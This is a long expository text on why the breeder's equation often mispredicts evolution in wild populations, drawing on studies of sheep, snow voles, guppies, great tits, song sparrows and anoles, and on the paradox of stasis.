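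Selection also favoured flycatchers with high breeding values for condition, not just those with high measured condition. On Rum, by contrast, stags with genes for heavy antlers had no clear advantage. The flycatchers' genes seem to have changed in the direction the breeder's equation predicts, but a worsening environment lowered the birds' condition by more than the genetic change raised it.

This conclusion depends on breeding values, which cannot be observed and must be estimated, and two criticisms of such estimates appeared within a decade. Postma (2006), in *Implications of the difference between true and predicted breeding values*, stressed that an estimated breeding value can differ from the true one. For an animal with no measured relatives, the estimate is h² times its own deviation from the average, as in the breeder's equation. If the analysis ignored the herd's dry year, which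 made every young animal 2 kg lighter, their estimated breeding values would therefore fall by 0.6 kg with no change in their genes. Wild pedigrees contain many poorly connected animals, so a trend in estimated breeding values can partly reflect the trend in measured weights. Adding the year of birth to the model reduces this bias but may not remove it.

The other criticism is that researchers had often treated estimated breeding values as exact measurements, as Hadfield, Wilson and colleagues showed in *The Misuse of BLUP in Ecology and Evolution* (2010). (BLUP, best linear unbiased prediction, is the usual method of estimating breeding values.) Estimates for relatives also share errors. If the estimate for one successful father is too high, the estimates for his offspring also tend to be too high, and a few such errors can shift the average of a whole generation. Hadfield and colleagues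 proposed drawing many possible sets of breeding values from the model, fitting a trend to each, and comparing these trends with simulations in which only drift operates. They applied the test to Soay sheep and great tits, and in both cases it did not support trends that earlier studies had reported.

The flycatcher study is better evidence that breeding values rose than that they rose by more than drift would allow. The bias Postma described pulls estimates towards the observed trend, so it should have made the breeding values appear to fall. The comparison with drift is less secure because the analysis came nine years before the stricter test.

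### A second look at the Soay sheep

One of the two cases that failed the stricter test later regained support. Between 1985 and 2005, the average weight of adult Soay sheep fell by 100–200 g a year, while their estimated breeding values for weight rose by 5–10 g a year. Using the stricter test, Hadfield and colleagues found about the same rise, but it was no longer statistically significant.

Hunter, Ashraf and colleagues (2022), in *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait*, added ten years of data and a different way of estimating breeding values. They estimated how much each of 35,882 genetic markers contributed to weight, using 1,168 sheep with both adult weights and DNA records. They then added up these contributions to estimate breeding values for another 5,627 sheep that had DNA records but no adult weight, so a sheep's own weight could not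 bias its estimate.

Between 1990 and 2015, breeding values estimated from DNA rose by 11 g a year (95% interval 1 to 20), and those estimated from the pedigree rose by 15 g (2 to 29). The probability that drift alone explains the rise is between 2% and 6%, depending on the method. Measured weight fell by 67 g a year over the whole study, so the genetic gain offset about a sixth of the loss from other causes. Milder winters may be one of those causes, because they allow small sheep to survive that would once have died.

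The two methods still disagreed about the last ten years, 2005 to 2015. The pedigree estimates fell by 23 g a year, while the DNA estimates kept rising at about the earlier rate. Hunter and colleagues suspect the pedigree estimates are wrong, since the youngest sheep have few weighed descendants.

The breeder's equation still fails for the sheep, whose genes seem to have changed in the predicted direction but much more slowly than forecast. The single-trait forecast was a gain of 0.57 kg per generation. At 11 g a year, that gain would take about 50 years, far longer than a generation of sheep.

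### Snow voles: a forecast with the wrong sign

The breeder's equation at least predicted the right direction of genetic change in the flycatchers and the sheep, but not in a population of Alpine snow voles, where the observed average hid the error.

Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues (2017, *Bigger Is Fitter?*) followed snow voles from 2006 to 2014 on an isolated scree slope in Switzerland, about 2,030 m above sea level. They trapped the voles several times each summer, recorded 3,382 captures of 937 animals, and worked out parentage from DNA. Heavier voles survived better and had more offspring. The selection differential was 0.86 g, against an average adult mass of 41.7 g, and the heritability was 0.21. A generation lasts about 1.2 years, so the breeder's equation predicted a gain of 0.17 g a year (the rounded figures here give 0.15).

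| Change in body mass | Grams per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder's equation | +0.17 | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| Observed average, adjusted for age and sex | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Trend in estimated breeding values | −0.07 | −0.16 to 0.01 |
| Genetic covariance with fitness | −0.29 | −0.55 to −0.07 |

The genetic covariance points to a decline, and drift is very unlikely to have produced it. The trend in breeding values is only a quarter as steep and its interval just includes zero, but any bias towards the observed trend would have flattened it. A biologist who saw only the first two rows would probably conclude that the voles had evolved a little more slowly than expected, or not at all.

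If genes lowered the voles' average mass by 0.29 g a year and it still rose by 0.08 g a year, something else must have added about 0.37 g a year, or 0.15 g with the smaller genetic estimate. The cause is unknown, but the number of voles fell during the study, which may have left more food for each one.

The change in conditions may even result from the evolution it hides. *Adaptation to a novel family environment* reports a laboratory case in burying beetles. As the beetles adapted to having no parental care after hatching, the density of their larvae changed too. Density strongly affects larval mass, so a researcher who weighed the larvae without counting them could misjudge how their growth had evolved.

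Dividing the voles' covariances by the matching variances gives a rough idea of how badly the breeder's equation fits. An extra gram from breeding values was associated with about 8% fewer offspring than average, while an extra gram from any other source was associated with about 7% more. Breeding values account for only a fifth of the variance, so the measured association between mass and number of offspring is positive.

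### Why the heavier voles survived

Selection on another trait that shares genes with body mass could produce this pattern, as selection for milk did with fertility in Holsteins. Bonnet and colleagues tested this with the two other traits they had measured, body length and tail length. Both had positive genetic correlations with mass, and selection did not act strongly against either. A forecast from all three traits was almost the same as the forecast from mass alone.

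They also tested whether large young come from parents with few offspring, which would work against genes for size. This conflict would require a negative genetic correlation between juvenile size and adult breeding success. The estimate was 0.21, but its interval runs from −0.24 to 0.74, so the result is evidence only against a strong conflict.

Genes for greater mass had a clearly negative covariance only with the survival of juveniles over their first winter. Their covariances with yearly breeding success and adult survival were close to zero. Genes for juvenile and adult mass overlap heavily, with a genetic correlation of 0.88, so selection on juveniles can lower the mass of adults too.

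Yet heavier juveniles survived better, probably because they were older when the researchers weighed them. Young voles leave the burrow at about three weeks and 12 to 20 g, and can reach 50 g by the end of the season. A juvenile first caught late in its growth is heavy and has already survived several risky weeks. Kruuk (2017), in *A new explanation for unexpected evolution in body size*, points out that an animal first weighed a month later has one month less in which it could die before the next count. Age at weighing therefore creates an association between mass and survival that is not genetic, much as food did among the stags. The analysis separated juveniles from adults but could not adjust for each juvenile's exact age.

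### The short-summer hypothesis

This explains the misleading positive association but not why genes for greater mass are harmful. Bonnet and colleagues propose that a vole with genes for a large adult body needs longer to finish growing, and is more likely to die if snow arrives before it has finished. Short summers would then favour genes for small adults, especially among juveniles born late in the season.

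To test this, they fitted a growth model to every juvenile caught at least once and estimated its birth date and the mass it would have reached as an adult. These estimates allowed them to compare juveniles weighed at different ages. Growth rate was almost unrelated to predicted adult mass, so juveniles with a smaller adult mass generally needed less time to reach it. Breeding began on average 40 days after the snow melted, which left a limited season for growth.

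In 2006 and 2007, when the snow-free season was long, predicted adult mass had no detectable effect on survival (a selection gradient of −0.002). In 2008–2014 the seasons were shorter and the gradient was −0.10. Selection against large predicted mass was also stronger among juveniles born closer to the first snowfall. With these gradients, the breeder's equation predicts a decline of between 0.24 and 0.72 g a year, a range that includes the 0.29 g from the genetic covariance. The equation therefore gives a reasonable answer when the trait is predicted adult mass instead of mass at capture.

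That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both figures come from the same voles and depend heavily on the same juvenile deaths. The calculation also assumes that predicted adult mass has the same additive genetic variance as measured mass. Only two of the summers compared were long, and nobody has directly observed development time or manipulated season length. Bonnet and colleagues call their scenario partly speculative and say they cannot rule out another pressure. The evidence that a genetic decline occurred, and that it occurred through juvenile survival, doesn't depend on the snow hypothesis.

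Kruuk regards the explanation as a variation on a missing trait, with development time as one of the missing traits. On this view, the multivariate breeder's equation failed here because it left out traits, even though every trait it included behaved as expected.

### Guppies in a crowded stream

The genetic covariance with fitness gave the right sign for the voles, as far as anyone can tell. But it is estimated from field data, and a changing environment can make that estimate misleading too. An experiment on Trinidadian guppies could show this because the researchers had independent evidence of how the fish had evolved.

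In March 2008 biologists moved guppies from a river with many predators into a section of stream with few predators and no guppies. Barriers kept other guppies out, so immigration could not change the genetic average. In *Environmental Change, If Unaccounted, Prevents Detection of Cryptic Evolution*, Potter, Bassar and colleagues (2020) analysed the next three years, or about four and a half guppy generations. They studied the length at which males matured, using records for 851 males with known lifetime breeding success.

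For the independent check, researchers collected young fish every year from the introduced and ancestral populations and bred both for two generations in the laboratory under the same conditions. Any remaining difference between the grandoffspring in this common-garden experiment should be genetic. By the third year, the introduced males were about half a millimetre longer at maturity than the ancestral ones. In the stream, the average length of males at maturity fell from 17.7 mm to 17.4 mm over the three years, so measurements there did not show the genetic increase.

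The table shows how far each method's forecast fell short of the genetic gain in the common garden. Potter and colleagues ran every calculation twice, once ignoring the environment and once allowing for the season and the number of fish per square metre when each male matured.

| Method | Shortfall, environment ignored (mm) | Shortfall, environment included (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic covariance with fitness | 0.93 | 0.02 |
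| Trend in estimated breeding values | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Breeder's equation | 0.22 | 0.34 |

When the analysis ignored the environment, the genetic covariance predicted that males would mature at a smaller size, with a probability of 85%. When the analysis included the environment, it predicted a larger size, with a probability of 87%. The population had grown quickly, so sons matured at densities about 40% higher than their fathers had. Crowding stunts guppies and reduces their breeding success. Fathers and sons therefore differed in both traits for non-genetic reasons, and the first analysis, which did not account for crowding, mixed these differences into its genetic estimates.

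The breeder's equation predicted the direction of change correctly both times, but at best it predicted only about half the gain. Accounting for crowding made the predictions slightly worse. Potter and colleagues suspect that the equation left out other traits that share genes with size and affect breeding success.

Crowding probably also caused the genetic change. Larger guppies compete better when food is scarce, and breeding values for size began to rise only in the third year, when the stream was fullest. Food scarcity thus favoured genes for larger size while limiting how large the fish grew.

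The improvement from 0.93 to 0.02 mm is less impressive than it looks because the interval around the second figure runs from −0.83 to 0.93 mm. The conditions were also unusual, since density rose almost thirtyfold in under three years and earlier work had given the researchers good reasons to measure it. Researchers studying another species may not know which feature of the environment to include. They often add the year to the model instead, but this can also absorb some of the genetic change.

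### Baboons: hidden evolution or too high a forecast

Cryptic evolution is hard to refute without a common garden experiment, because an unmeasured environmental effect of the right size can explain any gap between forecast and observation. The baboons of Amboseli in Kenya, which researchers have followed since 1971, illustrate this difficulty.

Tuliozi, Archie and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated*, estimated a heritability of 0.25 for the number of surviving offspring a female has in her lifetime. Nearly all the genetic variation was in whether she lived long enough to raise her first. Because the trait is fitness itself, selection always favours higher values. The estimates imply that the average number of surviving offspring should have quintupled in two generations, but the population has grown only modestly. Estimated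 breeding values for yearly survival also rose, enough that a female born in 2022 should have been about 15% more likely to survive a year than one born in 1971, but no such improvement was visible.

The environment may have worsened. Some plants that matter to the baboons have declined sharply, and three-quarters of the variation in lifetime breeding success isn't genetic, so a modest deterioration could cancel a genetic gain. The forecast may also have been too high. An infant whose mother dies in its first year usually dies too, and daughters acquire their mothers' social rank, which affects the survival of their own young. Relatives therefore resemble one another partly for nongenetic reasons, which the model may count as genetic. These effects are hard to separate from genetic ones because the females' pedigree has 932 members but includes the mothers of only 828 and the fathers of only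 354.

Tuliozi and colleagues do not choose between the explanations. The predicted fivefold increase is so far from what happened that an inflated estimate of genetic variance probably explains at least part of the gap. An earlier analysis that included males gave a much lower variance for relative fitness, 0.23 rather than 0.90.

### Growing parents and offspring side by side

A researcher can separate genetic from environmental change directly by growing the same genetic stock in successive years, where it serves as a control line, and planting its offspring beside it. Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026) did this with partridge pea, an annual legume of the eastern and central United States, in *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*.

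The researchers collected plants from one site in Iowa, the Conard Environmental Research Area (CERA), and two in Minnesota, Grey Cloud Dunes and Kellogg-Weaver Dunes (called McCarthy Lake in the results). They made controlled crosses in a greenhouse to produce a large stock of seed from known families. Every autumn from 2014 to 2016, they planted a full set of these families near their original site, in the existing vegetation. In the second and third autumns, they also planted seeds from the previous year's plants. They measured fitness as the number of seeds produced per seed planted, so a value of 1 means that the population replaces itself.

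The genetic gain from selection comes from the first year's families. Weighting each family by its own seed production and subtracting the unweighted average gives

genetic gain = variance of family fitness ÷ average family fitness

This is the Robertson–Price identity with fitness as the trait. The environmental part is the year-to-year change in the repeated stock's average. The residual is the rest of the difference between parents and offspring. The table gives the six cases, calculated from the published averages.

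| Site and years | Parents | Genetic gain | Environment | Residual | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERA, 2015–16 | 0.80 | +0.15 | +2.85 | −2.61 | 1.19 |
| CERA, 2016–17 | 3.64 | +0.48 | −2.57 | −1.15 | 0.41 |
| Grey Cloud, 2015–16 | 2.02 | +0.17 | −1.10 | +0.99 | 2.08 |
| Grey Cloud, 2016–17 | 0.92 | +0.13 | +3.49 | −1.85 | 2.68 |
| McCarthy Lake, 2015–16 | 2.72 | +0.40 | −1.32 | +0.27 | 2.08 |
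| McCarthy Lake, 2016–17 | 1.40 | +0.35 | −0.56 | −0.26 | 0.94 |

The genetic gain was always positive, and it was statistically significant in every case except CERA in 2015–16. The environmental change was always larger than the genetic gain, and in four cases it was negative. In those four cases, the genetic gain offset 15% to 62% of the loss. At Grey Cloud in 2015–16, the offspring did about as well as their parents despite a much worse growing season, so someone who only counted seeds would have concluded that nothing had changed.

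The residual is a serious complication. If the genetic gain had carried over intact, the offspring should have produced more seeds than the parental stock grown again beside them in the same year. They did in only three of the six cases. At CERA in 2016 they produced 1.19 seeds each, and the parental stock produced 3.64.

Shaw and colleagues point to families that did well in one year and poorly in the next. This probably contributes, but the published variances suggest it cannot explain the CERA result on its own. Even if the best families of 2015 had been exactly the worst of 2016, the change in the mix of families would have lowered the average by only about 0.6 seeds, and the gap was 2.5.

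A difference in how the seeds were produced may explain more. The parental seeds came from plants pollinated by hand in a greenhouse, whereas the offspring's mothers were pollinated by bees in the field. Some of those offspring were probably inbred, although Shaw and colleagues expect the effect to be modest, and their mothers may have had fewer resources to put into each seed. Researchers avoided this difference in the guppies by raising both populations in the laboratory for two generations before comparing them, but that meant measuring the fish outside the stream where they had evolved.

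## Great tits on Vlieland: the effect of immigrants

Potter and colleagues put barriers in their stream to keep other guppies out, and Shaw and colleagues planted every seed themselves. In most wild populations, though, some of next year's breeders come from somewhere else. They bring their genes with them, a process biologists call gene flow, which the breeder's equation leaves out.

Let M be the share of next year's breeders that are new immigrants, and let d be the amount by which their average breeding value exceeds that of the other breeders. Then

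genetic change = change among local animals + M·d

The Price equation in its usual form has no term for M·d. It compares a population with its descendants, and an immigrant descends from nobody in that population, just as a newly released base model has no parent among the AI models already in use. When selection is weak, even a small M can have a larger effect than selection.

### Two populations on one island

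Vlieland is a Dutch island in the Wadden Sea, and woodland covers only about 9% of it. Great tits there breed in nest boxes that researchers have monitored every year since 1955. Birds in the small woods of the West historically laid larger clutches than those in the East, a few kilometres away. The gap averaged 1.1 eggs between 1980 and 1995.

*Gene flow maintains a large genetic difference in clutch size* (2005) attributes much of the gap to genetic differences caused by unequal immigration. Immigrants carry genes for large clutches. Few settled in the East, where selection removed their genes, so the eastern birds could adapt to the island by laying small clutches. More outside genes entered the West and kept clutches there large. DNA markers fit this account. According to *Neutral markers mirror small-scale quantitative genetic differentiation in an avian island population*, the western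 birds did not differ detectably from a mainland population 150 km away, but the eastern birds did.

Evans, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2026), in *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change*, followed both populations from 1980 to 2023. Fieldworkers ring nestlings and breeding adults, and count the eggs in each female's first clutch of the year. The researchers fitted an animal model to 7,198 clutches from 4,257 females, using a pedigree of 8,793 birds going back to 1955. They gave each wood its own time trend in each period, so that the effects of a change in food or weather would not be mistaken for genetic change. Following Hadfield and colleagues, they repeated every calculation on 2,000 sets of breeding values drawn from the model.

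On this estimate, the genetic gap between West and East before the experiment was 0.13 eggs (95% interval 0.01 to 0.25), much smaller than the observed gap of 1.1 eggs. The model gave each wood its own average, which may have absorbed part of the genetic difference.

### An experiment and its reversal

From 1996 to 2003, the researchers selected for small clutches in the West and large clutches in the East. In the West, they removed all the eggs of females whose first clutch was larger than that year's average. In the East, they removed all the eggs of females with small clutches, including any replacement clutches. The females could survive and breed again, so the selection worked only through their young.

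It changed the genetic difference between West and East by −0.36 eggs (interval −0.62 to −0.10), enough that the eastern birds now had the higher breeding values.

The difference that the experiment had created disappeared over the eight years after it ended. The selection differentials do not support the explanation that natural selection reversed the experiment's effect. The average yearly selection differential (S) from 2004 to 2011 was −0.048 eggs in the West and +0.051 in the East. Neither differs significantly from zero, and both have the opposite sign to what would have reduced the difference. If 11% of S became genetic change each year, as heritability implies, the difference should have grown by about 0.09 eggs over the eight years. Evans and colleagues suggest that one might call this a "paradox of change", the opposite of the usual puzzle about stasis.

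A similar experiment on house sparrows also ended in a reversal. *Reversal of response to artificial selection on body size* reports that the birds' yearly response closely followed the prediction while selection lasted (a correlation of 0.96), but their size then quickly returned to the old average. Natural selection for intermediate size contributed to the reversal, along with immigration and interbreeding between selected and unselected birds.

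### How much of S became genetic change

For the general test, Evans and colleagues left out the years of artificial selection and compared each year's S with the genetic change that followed. They used a yearly time step because many birds breed more than once. About 28% of western breeders and 44% of eastern ones survive to the next season. Each year, a female therefore scores 1 if she survives, plus half a point for each of her young that goes on to breed. A survivor with two such young scores 2. Dividing this score by the average for that year and place gives the relative fitness used to calculate S.

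The researchers acknowledge that the measure is imperfect because it attributes offspring survival to the mother, although survival depends partly on the offspring's own genes.

Males carry genes for clutch size but lay no eggs, so the expected genetic change is only half the heritability times S, as with the stags' antlers on Rum. Here it is 11% of S (interval 8% to 13%), which implies a heritability within years of about 0.22. The table compares this with the actual change.

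| Measure | All breeders | Without new immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between S and genetic change | 0.08 (−0.20 to 0.31) | 0.19 (−0.05 to 0.41) |
| Share of S that became genetic change | 3% (−7% to 14%) | 8% (−3% to 19%) |
| Observed share ÷ expected share | 0.31 (−0.64 to 1.36) | 0.74 (−0.34 to 1.77) |
| Probability that this ratio is below 1 | 91% | 68% |

Leaving out the new immigrants removes most of the shortfall, but the intervals in each column are wide enough to include both no response and the full 11%. The probability that excluding immigrants raises the share is 88.5%, which is only suggestive. Evans and colleagues write that accounting for immigration "greatly improved" the accuracy of their forecasts. That is generous, because even then the correlation is 0.19, so S explains less than 4% of the variation in yearly genetic change.

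Part of the difficulty is that there was little selection to respond to outside the experiment, where S varied no more between years and places than it would by chance. Drift still changes a population's genes, and the researchers recorded nearly every breeder, so S should have predicted some of the change. But in a population of this size, which of the birds with a given clutch size have the better genes is partly a matter of luck. Even a correct equation would leave a lot of scatter around its forecasts, and errors in the estimated breeding values add more.

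### Absolute and relative stasis

Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stasis. In absolute stasis, a population shows no genetic change in the direction of selection, while in relative stasis it changes genetically in that direction, but by less than the equation predicts. They conclude that the evidence from the great tits refutes absolute stasis and supports relative stasis.

The evidence for relative stasis is fairly good if immigrants are included and weak if they are left out. "Refute" is too strong a word for the case against absolute stasis, since the probability that any of the selection differential S became genetic change in the right direction is 73% for all breeders and 92% without the new immigrants.

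They also argue that stasis looks more common than it is. Biologists usually invoke it after a trait has failed to change. When a trait changes roughly as predicted, there is no paradox to write about, so the known cases are a biased sample. Comparing the prediction with the outcome every year, whether or not the outcome is puzzling, avoids this bias, but it also makes inconclusive results like this one much more likely.

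### Deaths, local recruits and immigrants

The population's average breeding value changes from one year to the next only because established breeders die, locally hatched birds breed for the first time, and immigrants arrive. Evans and colleagues calculate the contribution of each, using a method from Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's generalisation of the Price equation.

Suppose 100 birds have an average breeding value of 0 eggs. Fifty survive, with an average of −0.06. They are joined by 25 local recruits with an average of −0.12 and 25 immigrants with an average of +0.24. The new average is (50 × −0.06 + 25 × −0.12 + 25 × 0.24) ÷ 100 = 0, so the population appears unchanged.

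The contribution of deaths is the survivors' average minus the old average, or −0.06. The newcomers must then account for +0.06. Dividing this between the two kinds of newcomer is harder, because each bird's effect on the average depends on which birds are already there. If the local recruits join first, they lower the average from −0.06 to −0.08, and the immigrants then raise it by 0.08. If the immigrants join first, they raise it from −0.06 to +0.04, and the local recruits then lower it by 0.04. Nobody knows the real order in great tits, so the researchers average the two calculations, which here gives −0.03 for local recruits and +0.09 for immigrants. Deaths and local recruits together have lowered the average by 0.09, and immigration has raised it by the same amount.

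The experiment provided a check on the method, because the effect of removing eggs should appear among local recruits. As expected, local recruits changed the average breeding value by −0.07 eggs a year in the West (interval −0.14 to −0.01) and by +0.03 in the East (0.00 to 0.05). Immigrants should also have counteracted the experiment more strongly as each population diverged from the birds around it. This effect did grow in the East, but not detectably in the West.

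Clutch size was stable in both places, but for different reasons. In the West from 2012 to 2023, deaths, local recruits and immigrants each had a negligible effect on the average breeding value. In the East before the experiment, the average breeding value changed just as little, because immigrants raised it about as much as deaths and local recruitment lowered it.

S did not predict this fall in breeding values. It averaged +0.037 eggs a year in the East in that period, close to zero and slightly in favour of larger clutches. Evans and colleagues suggest that the breeding values fell because of selection on some other trait that shares genes with clutch size. The immigrants' descendants may explain part of the fall. They survived less well than other eastern birds in those years, and if they had inherited genes for large clutches, their deaths would have removed those genes whether or not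 large clutches were themselves harmful.

Immigration also explains most of the rapid change after the experiment. Without new immigrants, the average breeding value in the East would have stayed almost level from 2004 to 2011. In the West it would have kept falling by about 0.03 eggs a year (interval −0.11 to 0.04), away from its old level. Drift may explain this continued fall, since the interval includes zero and the West is the smaller population, with 2,167 identified breeders over the years against 4,850 in the East.

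The immigrants' breeding values are the least certain part of this accounting because their parents are unknown. The main model treats all birds of unknown parentage as coming from one source. An alternative model with a separate mainland source estimated the mainland average to be 0.39 eggs above that of the old island stock (interval 0.01 to 0.78). This model estimated individual breeding values very poorly, but gave nearly the same year-to-year changes as the main model.

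If the difference d were 0.39, immigrants making up 2% of breeders would raise the average by about 0.008 eggs in a year, while selection with an S of 0.05 would raise it by 0.0055. The true d is probably smaller, because the present island birds already have many mainland ancestors, but immigrants often make up well over 2% of breeders in wild bird populations.

Two decades after the experiment, the original difference between West and East had not returned. The average breeding value of immigrants did not change over the 44 years, but the share of eastern recruits that came from outside the nest boxes doubled, while the western share seems to have fallen. The descendants of immigrants in the East no longer survived worse than other birds. Conifer plantations on the island have given way to mixed woodland, which may suit mainland birds better, though nobody has tested this. Even a forecaster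 who knew the immigrants' genes exactly would have needed to predict how many would come and how their young would fare.

### What is special about islands

On a second island, Mandarte, roughly one immigrant a year was enough to counteract local evolution in song sparrows. The island covers about 6 hectares off the west coast of Canada. Reid, Arcese and colleagues (2021), in *Immigration counter‐acts local micro‐evolution of a major fitness component*, studied whether 2,478 young birds hatched from 1993 to 2018 survived to adulthood. Breeding values for survival rose by more than drift is likely to explain. With everything else held constant, this rise would have increased survival by 14 percentage points in females and 19 in males. Genes from immigrants reduced the gain by about 6 and 10 points, respectively. The remaining trend was slightly upward, but its interval included zero.

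Immigrants made up only 4% of Mandarte's adults on average, but their genes accumulated. On average, 42% of the expected ancestry of birds hatched in 1993 came from immigrants that had arrived since 1975, and for birds hatched in 2018 the figure was 69%. The population crashed in 1989, so the immigrants of that time contributed unusually heavily to later ancestry.

A bird that leaves Mandarte is counted as dead in the survival figures, so if immigrants pass on a tendency to move, their descendants will seem less fit than they are. Searches of the surrounding islands from 1998 to 2004 found no emigrants, but birds could have flown further.

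On both islands, researchers can ring nearly every local bird, so an unringed adult is almost certainly an outsider. This is harder on the mainland, where populations are also larger, so drift matters less. The terms M and d probably differ too. In *The Genetic Consequences of Dispersal and Immigration*, Estandía, Merino Recalde and colleagues (2026) studied great tits in Wytham Woods near Oxford, where a substantial share of the breeding birds are immigrants. The immigrants' DNA differed so little from that of local birds that the usual analyses showed no clear separation, although a machine-learning classifier could tell the two groups apart better than chance. Because birds constantly move between mainland woods, the population of any one wood has little opportunity to diverge from those around it.

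Immigration may matter less to a mainland forecast than it did on Vlieland when M is large and d is small. Evans and colleagues emphasise that immigrants are usually the majority of new breeders in bird studies, and that Vlieland became a test site for evolutionary forecasts because it is relatively closed. If immigrants matter there, they reason, researchers can't assume that immigration doesn't matter elsewhere. Yet in a recent poll that Evans and colleagues cite, evolutionary ecologists ranked gene flow as the least important of the factors that might limit adaptation to climate change. The Wytham result doesn't settle the question, because it concerns overall DNA differences, and immigrants can resemble local birds across the whole genome but differ in the genes for one trait.

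## Anole lizards in Florida: selection that keeps changing direction

On Vlieland, clutch size in the East stayed level because immigrants offset a genetic decline among the local birds. Body size can also stay level without immigration, if selection favours large animals one year and small ones the next and the effects cancel out.

This possibility is relevant to a wider puzzle, the paradox of stasis. Most traits in wild populations are heritable, and field studies often find selection on them. Over thousands of generations, even weak selection should add up to enormous changes, but fossils and living species show far smaller ones. Estes and Arnold (2007), in *Resolving the Paradox of Stasis*, analysed 2,639 measurements of how far traits had diverged in nature, over intervals from one generation to ten million. The average divergence equalled 0.84 standard deviations per million generations,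 a change that a breeder who selects strongly can exceed in two generations.

But the long-term figure is a net change. A population that gains half a standard deviation and then loses it has a net change of zero, no matter how fast it moved in between. Strong selection and plentiful genetic variation can therefore produce slow net change over a million generations, as long as the changes keep reversing.

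Biologists usually explain stasis by stabilising selection, in which animals near the average do best. James Stroud, an evolutionary biologist quoted by Georgia Tech, objects that field studies almost never find this kind of selection.

### Four species on one island

Stroud looked for stabilising selection in anoles, a group of mostly tree-climbing lizards, on a small island in the Fairchild Tropical Botanic Garden in Coral Gables, Florida. Four species live there: the American green anole, the Cuban brown anole, the bark anole and the much larger knight anole. Stroud caught the lizards, measured traits such as leg length, released them and later checked which had survived. The study covered five consecutive periods, or about three generations. If survival counts as fitness, S for a trait in one period is the survivors' average minus the average of all the lizards alive at the start of that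 period.

Stroud and colleagues reported in 2023 that longer-legged lizards survived better in some periods and shorter-legged ones in others, while in some periods leg length made no clear difference. Selection often reversed direction from one period to the next and rarely favored the average within a single period. But when the researchers combined the periods, survival in each species was highest close to that species' average. According to NC State, selection can change substantially over short spans of time without any obvious environmental cause.

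Simple arithmetic shows how reversals can add up to selection for the average. Suppose that short-legged lizards have a 30% chance of surviving one period, average lizards 50% and long-legged lizards 70%, and that the next period reverses these chances. Short-legged and long-legged lizards then both have a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% chance of surviving the two periods, while average lizards have a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance. More generally, if fitness is 1 + bz in one period and 1 − bz in the next, where z is the distance from the average, fitness over both is

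(1 + bz)(1 − bz) = 1 − b²z²

which is highest at z = 0. The advantage comes from multiplying. Averaging the two survival rates, as if each lizard lived through only one period, would give 50% for all three groups. But a family line goes through both periods even when no single lizard does, and leg length runs in families to the extent that it is heritable.

Some of the reversals may be sampling error. Few lizards live and die on a small island in one period, so estimates of S would vary even if selection never changed, as may have happened on Vlieland. The lizard study also measured survival but not breeding success, which could favour different leg traits. And three generations are too few to show that selection keeps cancelling out over the timescales on which the paradox is sharpest.

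Other field studies give mixed support. A study of Darwin's finches in the Galápagos, published at about the same time, also found that varying selection added up to a pattern of stabilising selection. In *Contemporary Survival Selection Fails to Explain Observed Patterns of Phenotypic Divergence*, Vidal, Cézilly and Pradel (2024) followed two suburban and two forest populations of a Cuban anole for 20 months to test whether differences in survival could explain the difference in body size between the habitats. Survival differences could not explain it, because the relation between size and survival was the same in both habitats. Females of intermediate size survived best, and size made no significant difference to male survival.

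In 2018 the Puerto Rican crested anole appeared in the Florida garden among the brown anoles, which fill a very similar ecological niche. Georgia Tech (2024) reports that Stroud's group observed natural selection as the two species competed. The brown anoles spent more time on the ground and evolved longer legs. A forecast of no change, based on the earlier reversals, would not have accounted for the new species.

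### One S and eight generations

The table shows an invented trait with a constant heritability of 0.3. All values are in standard deviations, and the breeder's equation holds exactly in every generation.

| Generation | S | Response | Total change so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40 | +0.120 | +0.120 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.075 | +0.045 |
| 3 | +0.10 | +0.030 | +0.075 |
| 4 | −0.35 | −0.105 | −0.030 |
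| 5 | +0.30 | +0.090 | +0.060 |
| 6 | −0.20 | −0.060 | 0.000 |
| 7 | +0.15 | +0.045 | +0.045 |
| 8 | −0.10 | −0.030 | +0.015 |

The eight values of S add up to +0.05, so the average ends 0.015 higher than it began. A biologist who measured S in the first generation and multiplied the response by eight would forecast a gain of 0.96. The same calculation from the fourth generation would forecast a loss of 0.84. Averaging the first three generations gives a forecast of +0.20, which has the right sign but is about 13 times the actual gain.

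Errors of this kind grow with the length of the forecast. Suppose S averages zero and varies independently between generations, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Multiplying one generation's S over 100 generations typically gives a forecast of about 0.3 × 0.25 × 100 = 7.5 standard deviations, up or down. The population's actual movement grows only with the square root of time, so after 100 generations it is typically about 0.3 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.75 standard deviations from where it started. Extrapolation also multiplies any error in the measured S by 100.

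Random reversals cannot explain long-term stasis, though. On the same assumptions, the population would typically be 75 standard deviations from its starting point after a million generations, compared with the 0.84 that Estes and Arnold found. The values of S must cancel out much more thoroughly than independent values would, so something must pull the average back after it moves.

### What pulls the average back

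An optimum would do it. If animals with some intermediate trait value do best, S is positive when the population is below that value and negative when it is above. For a trait with a standard deviation of 1, the selection gradient is

β = (θ − z̄)/(ω² + 1)

where θ is the optimum, z̄ is the population average and ω² measures how gently fitness falls away on either side of the optimum. With ω² at 3, a common value in field studies, a population one standard deviation below the optimum has a β of 0.25. If the heritability is 0.4, the average rises by 0.1 in the next generation, or a tenth of the gap, and by less in each generation after that. One S is therefore a poor guide even when the environment is perfectly steady, because the response to it reduces the next S.

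Estes and Arnold tested six models against their database. Only one, in which the optimum moves within fixed limits, fitted the data across all timescales. In their version, the optimum moves once, by up to about six standard deviations, and they treat this single shift as representing the net result of many.

Hansen and Houle (2004), in *Evolvability, Stabilizing Selection, and the Problem of Stasis*, had already argued that an optimum doesn't explain stasis unless we can also explain why the optimum stays in place. Nearly all placental mammals keep their bodies at 37–38 °C, but an Arctic lemming and an African elephant seem unlikely to have the same ecological optimum, given how much they differ in size and climate. Hansen and Houle also reject the idea that many local populations follow separate optima whose changes average out, since there is no obvious reason why the changes should cancel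 exactly.

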